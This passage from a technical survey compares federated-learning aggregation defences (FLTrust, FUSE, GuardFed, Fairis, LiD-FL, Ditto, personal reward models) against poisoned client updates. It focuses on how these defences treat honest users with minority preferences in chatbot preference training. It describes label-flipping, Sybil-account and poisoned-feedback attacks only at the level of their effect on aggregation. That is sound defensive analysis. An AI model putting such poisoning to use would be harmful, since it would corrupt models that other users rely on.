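Raising $q$ from 0 to 1 cut the variance by 211 without screening, but by only 65 with it, because screening removed some of the updates that fairness weighting had enlarged. The loss of fairness did not show in the accuracy, which rose slightly at $q = 1$.

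The size filter did help against attacks. With four attackers and $q = 1$, its lowest accuracy under any attack was 81.5%, compared with 71.1% for the trimmed mean and 61.1% with no defence. Krum and the coordinate-wise median scored only about 62% even without attackers. With the filter, the variance under attack ranged from 72 to 437, and Zhou and colleagues draw no conclusion about fairness in that setting.

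In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning*, Basharat, Bian and colleagues (2025) drop the shortest updates as well as the longest. In q-fair training, the shortest updates tend to come from clients the model already serves well, so dropping them should do little harm to fairness. With $q = 1$ and some clients sending random noise, they report a variance of 116, against 350 for the one-sided filter. This comparison is hard to trust because, for the two lower values of $q$, their figures for the one-sided filter are identical to those of Zhou and colleagues, who divided the mail differently and had no attackers in that test.

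A filter based on size can't resolve the ambiguity, because a client's message is its loss multiplier times its ordinary update. Sun and colleagues point out that doubling the multiplier and halving the update leaves the message unchanged. Their method, FUSE, therefore checks each update's direction as well as its size. The server uses 20 trusted examples of each class to work out what update that class would produce. An honest client's update should be roughly a mix of these class updates, with no negative amounts. FUSE first rejects updates whose amounts add up to an implausibly large total, then those that no such mix can approximate.

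On CIFAR-10, FUSE kept accuracy at 73.9% under the worst of seven attacks, compared with 43.8% for the best rival and 12.2% for the filter by Zhou and colleagues, which is barely better than guessing. But FUSE assumes that clients agree on what each class looks like. In the disputed-pair example, the dissenter's update is the majority's with its sign reversed. If the trusted examples reflect the majority's preferences, no positive multiple of the majority's update can explain the dissenter's. FUSE would therefore rate the dissenter as just as suspicious as a client who flips labels.

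### Letting the server learn the weights

Instead of fixing a formula, the server can treat the weights as something to optimise. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, choose them to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,F_i\Big(\theta - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j g_j\Big)$$

where $g_j$ is client $j$'s gradient and $\alpha$ is the step size. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. The operator also sets a maximum for any single weight and a limit on how many clients may have a weight above zero.

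In each round, the server sends the clients a trial model, and they return their losses and gradients on it. The server then raises the weight of clients whose gradients point the same way as the group's and lowers the weight of clients that report high losses. It keeps the highest weights up to the limit and sets the rest to zero. This takes two exchanges with the clients per round instead of one.

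With 200 clients, 40% of whom flipped their labels, the method reached 70.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.2% for the best alternative. The weights usually settled within 20 rounds. Parsa and colleagues argue that unequal weights also help when the remaining honest clients have an uneven mix of classes, because the server can compensate for it.

For a user with unusual preferences, however, this does the opposite of fairness weighting. Suppose the ten users with the disputed pair take part, and the operator allows only nine weights above zero. The dissenter's gradient points the opposite way from the group's, and after the first step the dissenter's loss is also the highest. The server immediately sets this user's weight to zero, and nothing later causes it to raise the weight again. An attacker can try to avoid this by reporting a falsely low loss, because clients report their own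 losses. Parsa and colleagues prove a separate guarantee for attackers who lie about their losses, but an honest dissenter who reports a high loss still loses weight.

Weights that the server derives from the clients' own data also depend on who is in the majority. *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (2026) includes a test with five clients, three of them unreliable. A rival method that weighted clients by closeness to a median gave the three unreliable clients 31% of the weight each and the two reliable ones 4% each. The unreliable clients had bad data, but two honest communities that disagreed with three others could lose influence in the same way.

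## Using evidence beyond the updates, or training more than one model

When an attacker and an honest user with unusual preferences send the same update, the server cannot treat them differently by choosing weights based on the updates alone. It needs other information, such as examples from a source it trusts or records about the accounts. The developer can also train several models, so that users who disagree no longer have to share one.

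### Trusted examples

*FLTrust* (2020) introduced a defence in which the server collects a small set of examples that it knows to be free of poisoning, for instance 100 of them. In each round, the server trains on these examples as if it were a client, which gives it a reference update $g_0$. It then processes the clients' updates as follows:

1. It gives each update a trust score, which is the cosine of the angle between that update and $g_0$. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction, and the server replaces negative scores with zero.
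2. It rescales every update to the length of $g_0$.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, using the trust scores as weights.

In symbols, with $c_i$ for the cosine of client $i$, the result is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j \max(0, c_j)}\sum_i \max(0, c_i)\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}\,\Delta_i$$

Checking clients against trusted examples works even when most clients are attackers. The paper proves a limit on the final model's error for any number of attackers, assuming that the trusted examples and the clients' data come from the same distribution. The model still learns mostly from the clients' data. In *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026), a model trained only on 100 trusted images classified at most 28.7% of test images correctly. A federated method that used the same number of trusted images to check its clients exceeded 80% (the paper gives both 84% and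 89%), although 60% of the clients flipped their labels. The clients' images all came from one distribution, so the test had no atypical honest clients.

When users disagree, the trusted examples can decide the outcome alone. In the disputed-pair example, nine users prefer response A, one prefers B, and all ten updates lie along a single line. The server ignores every update that points away from the reference update and rescales the others to its length, so the result is the reference update itself. If the trusted labels all favour A, the dissenter has no influence, but if they all favour B, the model learns to prefer B even though nine users prefer A. If 10% of the trusted labels favour B, training stops when the model predicts a 90% probability that A is preferred, as it does with the plain mean. The model then reflects the dissenting view because the trusted set includes it, and the dissenter's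 own update still has no effect.

People who rate topics missing from the trusted set also lose influence. Suppose one parameter covers ordinary topics and another covers the rare disease that 40 of the 1,000 users have. The trusted examples and the other 960 users propose (1, 0). A patient who rates only answers about the disease proposes (0, 1), which is at a right angle to the reference and gets zero weight. Patients who rate both kinds of answer propose (1, 1) and score 0.71. If all 40 do this, the disease parameter rises by 0.02, half as much as with the mean. An attacker who agrees with everyone on ordinary topics but reverses the ratings about the disease proposes (1, −1) and also scores 0.71.

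Collecting a small trusted set that covers everyone is hard. *FLTrust* mentions that Google had employees type on its Gboard phone keyboard to create trusted data for next-word prediction, but Google's employees are not a random sample of Gboard users. Even a random sample of 100 users has a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population.

### Separate references for separate groups

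In *FoggyTrust*, Rassou and Gonzalez (2026) tried to fix this by giving each group of similar clients its own trusted set. The server applies FLTrust within each group and then combines the results, using a plain average in the simplest version. In most of the experiments, 100 clients formed ten groups based on their most common image class, and each group had its own 100 trusted examples.

On CIFAR-10, the method's accuracy was more than 50% higher than FLTrust's, in relative terms, under attacks designed to defeat Krum and the trimmed mean. It did not consistently beat FLTrust under label flipping, the attack most like poisoned feedback. On wildlife photographs from three African regions, a plain average with no defence did best in every test, including those with attackers. The method also needs much more trusted data. Dividing one set of 100 examples among the ten groups reduced accuracy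 on handwritten digits without an attack from 96.3% to 78.8%.

These groups had atypical data, but anyone could have labelled their photographs correctly. For a group with unusual preferences, the trusted labels would have to come from people who share those preferences. Someone would have to know that the group exists and find members whose ratings are sincere, which again requires telling honest users from attackers, though on a smaller scale.

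For federated preference training, Jiang and colleagues propose, but have not tested, replacing the server's examples with a few trusted participants called anchor clients. The server would reject updates that differ too much from the anchors' in direction or length. In the disputed-pair example, if the anchors came from the majority, the server would reject the dissenter's updates for their direction at every step, and late in training for their length as well. The server could instead accept any update that resembles at least one anchor's. A community would then need only one trusted member among the anchors for its updates to be accepted, but the server would also accept updates from an attacker who copied that member.

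### Scoring updates by fairness

Distance from a reference is a poor measure of honesty when honest users differ, so some methods also check what an update does. GuardFed, which Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *GuardFed*, designed for decisions about people, combines the two. It multiplies FLTrust's score by a penalty for unequal treatment:

$$\text{trust}_i = \max(0, c_i)\,e^{-\tau\,\text{Fair}_i}$$

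$\text{Fair}_i$ is the difference between two groups, such as men and women, in the share of positive cases that the client's model recognises. The operator chooses $\tau$, which sets the severity of the penalty. The server averages the updates that score above a threshold and discards the rest.

To build its reference, the server in the experiments held 1% of the original training data and generated synthetic records equal to another 4%. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, a fifth of the clients were attackers who tried to make the model both less accurate and less fair. With uneven data across clients, the results were:

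| Method | Accuracy (%) | Gap between racial groups (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 65.6 | 22.7 |
| FLTrust | 64.6 | 20.6 |
| GuardFed | 65.8 | 3.7 |

GuardFed therefore helped a group that the operator had named in advance, but it would not help users whom nobody had thought to name. The synthetic records imitate the patterns in the 1% sample, so a community missing from the sample is also missing from the synthetic 4%. The threshold makes this worse, since an honest client just below it has no influence.

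Fairis, by Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, doesn't use a reference update. Each client measures the same kind of gap on its own data and reports it as a score $F_k$ between 0 and 1. The server limits the length of every update and gives client $k$ the weight

$$\omega_k = \frac{\eta - F_k}{\sum_j (\eta - F_j)}$$

The operator sets $\eta$ slightly above 1, so every client keeps some weight. If three clients report 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, and $\eta$ is 1.01, they get 44%, 44% and 11% of the weight. An honest client with an unusual update loses no weight under this rule as long as its model treats the two groups alike.

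In a test on Taiwanese credit data with three clients, the attacker lost only about half a percentage point of accuracy, too little for an accuracy check to detect. Fairis still reduced the attacker's weight from a third to 19.8%. On American income data, however, it gave a similar attacker 34.3%, slightly more than an equal share, because the honest clients' data led to unequal predictions, making their models less fair on average than the attacker's.

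Fairness scores from individual clients can also miss unfairness across their combined data. Trivedi and colleagues give a computer-checked example in which every client reports a gap of zero, but the gap across all their data is 98 percentage points. Most disputes about chatbot answers, such as whether they should be long or short, have no agreed fairness score for clients to report.

The method depends on honest reporting, since a client that falsely reports a score of zero gets the largest possible weight. Trivedi and colleagues note that authentication would show who sent a score but not whether it is correct. They suggest a cryptographic proof that the client calculated the score properly. Such a proof would not show that the underlying ratings are sincere, because an attacker can calculate a correct score from poisoned feedback.

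### Evidence about accounts

An identity check can show that a real person controls an account, and perhaps that this person has no other account, but it too can't show that the person means what they report.

Knowing the number of people is still useful. *LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) points out that an honest majority can't be assumed under a Sybil attack, in which one attacker creates many false identities. In the earlier example with 1,000 honest users, an attacker's 100 accounts raised an average score from 0 to 0.09. With one account per person, the attacker could raise it only to 0.001.

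Identity checks can also make it reasonable to stop rejecting dissenters. In the earlier example, 100 sincere dissenters and 20 attackers behaved identically, so rejecting all of them did less harm only if accepting one attacker was more than five times as bad as rejecting one honest user. If one person holds all 20 attacking accounts, an identity check leaves one attacker among the 100 sincere dissenters, and accepting that attacker would have to be more than 100 times as bad to justify rejecting everyone. But if the accounts belong to 20 people whom a company has paid to vote, they all pass the check and the ratio stays at five.

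Some honest people will fail or refuse identity checks. People without identity documents can't complete some checks, and members of a community that distrusts institutions may be especially unwilling to hand over documents. If half of the 100 sincere dissenters refuse, their view loses half its weight.

An account's history gives a different kind of evidence. Suppose that 60 of the 100 dissenters have used the service for at least a year, compared with only one of the 20 attackers:

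| Account | Sincere dissenters | Attackers | Chance that a user is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a year old | 60 | 1 | 1.6% |
| Newer | 40 | 19 | 32% |

An operator who accepted updates only from older accounts would remove 19 of the 20 attackers and 40 honest newcomers. Because a newcomer is about twice as likely to be honest as to be an attacker, the operator might reduce the weight of new accounts instead of rejecting them. Account age becomes weaker evidence once attackers know it is used, because they can buy old accounts or open new ones and wait.

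Sudden coordinated voting is similarly ambiguous. Twenty accounts that rate the same obscure answer within an hour may belong to a company promoting a remedy, or to members of a patients' group whose newsletter just mentioned it. An operator who treats the pattern as a reason to investigate, rather than as proof of an attack, could ask the group about it.

### Keeping a list of models

If the server can't tell which group of clients is honest, it can keep a model for each plausible answer, an approach called list-decodable learning. If only 30% of clients are honest, for example, the attackers could form two more groups of the same size, each as consistent as the honest one. No method can then reliably pick the right model, but a list of three can include it.

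LiD-FL applies this idea to federated learning. The server keeps a list of $q$ models, and each round goes like this:

1. The server picks a model from the list and a client, both at random.
2. The client trains the model on its own data, and the server adds the result to the list.
3. Every client votes for the model that makes the smallest error on its data. Attackers can vote however they like.
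4. The server removes the model with the fewest votes.

If the honest share of clients is $\gamma$, the list needs at least $1/\gamma$ models, rounded down. With 40% honest clients, two are enough. Each vote has three candidates, so the one with the fewest votes has at most a third of the total. If all honest clients vote for the same model, it gets at least 40% of the votes and stays on the list.

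Liu and colleagues tested this with 35 clients, 60% of them attackers, on images of handwritten characters. Under the worst of six attacks, the best model on the list classified 71% of the images correctly, while the median, the geometric median and two other rules scored 1% or less. The researchers tested every model on the list and reported the highest accuracy, so achieving 71% in practice depends on someone choosing the right model.

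The clients in this experiment had similar data, so honest clients tended to favour the same model. The guarantee also assumes similar data, and Liu and colleagues leave dissimilar data to future work. If the 40% split into two camps of 20% with opposite preferences, a list of two would no longer protect either camp. A list of five would give each camp enough votes to keep a model, if its members voted for the same one.

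The same arithmetic could protect dissenters where most clients are honest. With a list of ten models, any group that makes up more than one eleventh of the clients and votes together can keep its preferred model on the list. Ten sincere dissenters among 100 clients could do this, but so could ten attackers.

Someone must then choose a model from the list. Liu and colleagues suggest that each client test the models on its own data and use whichever it finds acceptable. This works well for people who have rated enough answers, since a bad model on the list harms only those who pick it. A new user has no ratings to test with, so the developer has to offer a default and must again decide which group to trust. The voting also requires every client to download and test the candidates in each round, which would be slow with large language models.

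### A separate model for each user

Personalisation goes further than a list and gives every user their own model. In Ditto, a method from Li, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Ditto*, the clients train a shared model $w^*$ in the usual way, and client $k$ also trains a personal model $v_k$ by minimising

$$F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|v_k - w^*\|^2$$

The first part is the personal model's error on the client's own data, and the second penalises distance from the shared model. If $\lambda$ is zero, each client learns alone. As $\lambda$ grows, the personal models approach the shared one.

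The ten-user example shows what this does for a dissenter. If the error is half the squared distance from the value $a$ that a user wants, the personal model settles at $(a + \lambda w^*)/(1+\lambda)$. The table gives the result for a dissenter who wants −1 when the server uses the median, 0.95, and for a majority user who wants 1 when the server uses the plain mean, which the attacker has pulled to −0.5:

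| $\lambda$ | Dissenter, shared model at 0.95 | Majority user, shared model at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −0.82 | 0.86 |
| 1 | −0.03 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.77 | −0.36 |

With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the dissenter gets a model close to the one they want even though the median ignores them, and the attack has little effect on the majority user's model. But personalisation can't replace a robust rule. If the attacker sent −1,000, the plain mean would be −99.5, and even with $\lambda$ at 0.1 the majority user's model would be −8.1. Using the median for the shared model and a small $\lambda$ protects both users, whatever the attacker sends.

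Li and colleagues measured how accurately the honest clients' models recognised handwritten characters. These are percentages under several attacks:

| Method | No attack | 50% of clients have wrong labels | 80% of clients have wrong labels | 20% send enlarged harmful updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 80.4 | 72.7 | 57.4 | 31.4 |
| Shared model with fairness weights | 80.9 | 56.2 | 47.8 | 29.9 |
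| Each client alone | 62.8 | 62.7 | 60.7 | 62.0 |
| Ditto | 83.4 | 76.2 | 67.2 | 61.3 |

Across all the datasets and attacks tested, Ditto was about six percentage points more accurate than the strongest robust method. Without attacks, it was about five points more accurate than the fairness-weighted method, with about 10% less variance between clients. In the last column, clients that trained alone did slightly better than those using Ditto, because the attackers had badly damaged the shared model. Limiting the length of updates to the shared model raised Ditto's accuracy under that attack by two points when 20% of clients were attackers and by 12 points when 10% were.

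These clients had atypical data, but no client wanted an image of a 7 labelled as a 1, so the experiment doesn't show how well personal models serve people who want opposite answers.

### Personal reward models

Kim and colleagues studied that case with their four equal groups of simulated clients, who wanted different styles of answer. The shared reward model started at chance level, but after each client trained its own copy for ten steps on its own comparisons, these personal models predicted 93.5% of choices correctly. When the clients started instead from a reward model trained centrally for their own group, the personal models predicted 91.5% correctly.

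Kim and colleagues explain that clients with opposite tastes still agree on how two responses differ. For example, they can all recognise which answer is elementary and which is PhD-level. The shared model learns this distinction from all 40 clients, while their opposite opinions about which answer is better cancel out. A client then needs to provide only a few comparisons for the model to learn which kind of answer that client prefers.

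When one side is larger, the opinions don't cancel out, and the shared model is a worse starting point for the minority. A median or Krum could bias the shared model further towards the majority by excluding the minority's updates entirely, so there is still reason to include those updates when users also have personal models.

FedGD, the remedy Kim and colleagues propose, sorts the clients into groups during training and then draws equally from each group. A client in a group of five takes part three times as often as one in a group of 15. This could also help attackers. If two attackers joined the 40 clients and the server put them in a fifth group of their own, they would make up a fifth of the clients drawn, compared with 5% if every client were equally likely to be drawn.

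*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* uses a single reward model that takes an extra input, a short vector in which each client summarises its own comparisons. Two users with opposite tastes can then get opposite predictions from the same parameters. Finally, the server trains one language model that also takes the vector as input.

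A few comparisons give only a rough idea of someone's taste, so the method also uses other clients' vectors, and each client learns which ones resemble its own. This helps a new user whose taste is common. If someone has few ratings and a taste that nobody shares, the method may pull their vector towards people who want something else. The server also sorts clients into clusters of balanced size and draws each client's vector towards its cluster's centre. If 80 clients wanted helpful answers and 20 wanted cautious ones, two clusters of 50 would put at least 30 of the 80 with clients who wanted cautious answers.

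### What users still share

If users' ratings affected only their own models, the server would not need to judge their sincerity. An attacker who flipped every label would get bad answers from their own chatbot, while a sincere dissenter who submitted the same labels would get the answers they wanted.

In practice, personal models start from a shared model or stay tied to it, so false ratings can still affect other users through the shared part. Farhadkhani and colleagues' theorem on poisoned feedback concerns this kind of system. The shared part therefore still needs a defence, but a dissenter whom the defence excludes loses less than they would with a single model for everyone.

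Safety rules are harder to personalise. A chatbot tuned to the community that distrusts medical institutions might tell its members, or their children, to stop taking a drug they need. Jiang and colleagues leave open the question of how a developer can enforce safety limits on everyone when each client has its own preference settings. For distributed training in general, they suggest restricting the combined update to changes that meet safety constraints, filtering the models that clients upload, or requiring all clients to train on a common set of safety comparisons. The first two would miss a model like Ditto's, which never leaves the user's device, so the developer would have to check the model's answers or run the check on the device. Someone would also have to write the common safety comparisons and decide whether advice against a particular treatment is dangerous or a legitimate opinion.

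New users depend on the shared model most. Li and colleagues worked out the best $\lambda$ for a simple problem in which each user estimates a single number. With no attackers, it is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\tau^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations per user, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in each observation, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true values across users. Attackers make the best $\lambda$ smaller, because the shared model is then less reliable.

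This value is best for users on average, but it can be bad for someone far from the average. Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 1 and $\tau^2$ is 0.25. With four observations per user, the best $\lambda$ is 1, and a dissenter whose true value is 2 away from the shared model ends up 1 away from what they want. If they used only their own four observations, their typical error would be 0.5. With 100 observations, the best $\lambda$ is 0.04, and the pull towards the shared model moves them by less than 0.08.

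Ditto reduces this problem by letting each device set its own $\lambda$ according to how well the resulting model predicts examples held back from training. In the experiments, devices with fewer than four held-back examples used a preset value instead. A new user with unusual preferences would likewise have too few ratings to show that the shared model suits them badly.
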